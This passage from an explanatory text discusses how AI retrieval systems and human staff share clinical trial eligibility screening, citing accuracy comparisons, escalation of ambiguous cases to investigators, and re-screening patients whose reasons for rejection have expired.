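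Reviewers also make mistakes, like the screener who found only 4 of those 11. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* describes RECTIFIER, a retrieval system for a heart failure trial. Its accuracy on each of 13 criteria ranged from 97.9 to 100 percent, compared with 91.7 to 100 percent for study staff. Review probably works best when staff see the evidence and the open questions as well as the verdict. VERDICT's developers warn that a formal-looking explanation can make reviewers less careful about checking the extracted facts it relies on.

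Some eligibility decisions need someone who knows the patient. TrialTriage emails the investigator when a case is ambiguous, though its developers have tested it only on synthetic cases. Clinicians can also find patients a program misses. In *Feasibility of EHR-based prescreening for an adjuvant breast cancer trial*, a database query without a language model flagged 123 patients, and staff confirmed 18 as eligible after reading their charts. Clinicians identified three more whom the query had not flagged.

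A rejection can also go out of date. *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (Leach, Klusty and colleagues, 2025) treats eligibility as something that can change, and describes a system that suggests steps that could make a patient eligible later. If staff record the reason and date of each rejection, they can screen the patient again when a new test result arrives or a time window passes. For instance, the aspirin patient's ulcer would stop excluding her from the blood-thinner trial after June 2024, although she would still not meet the aspirin criterion.
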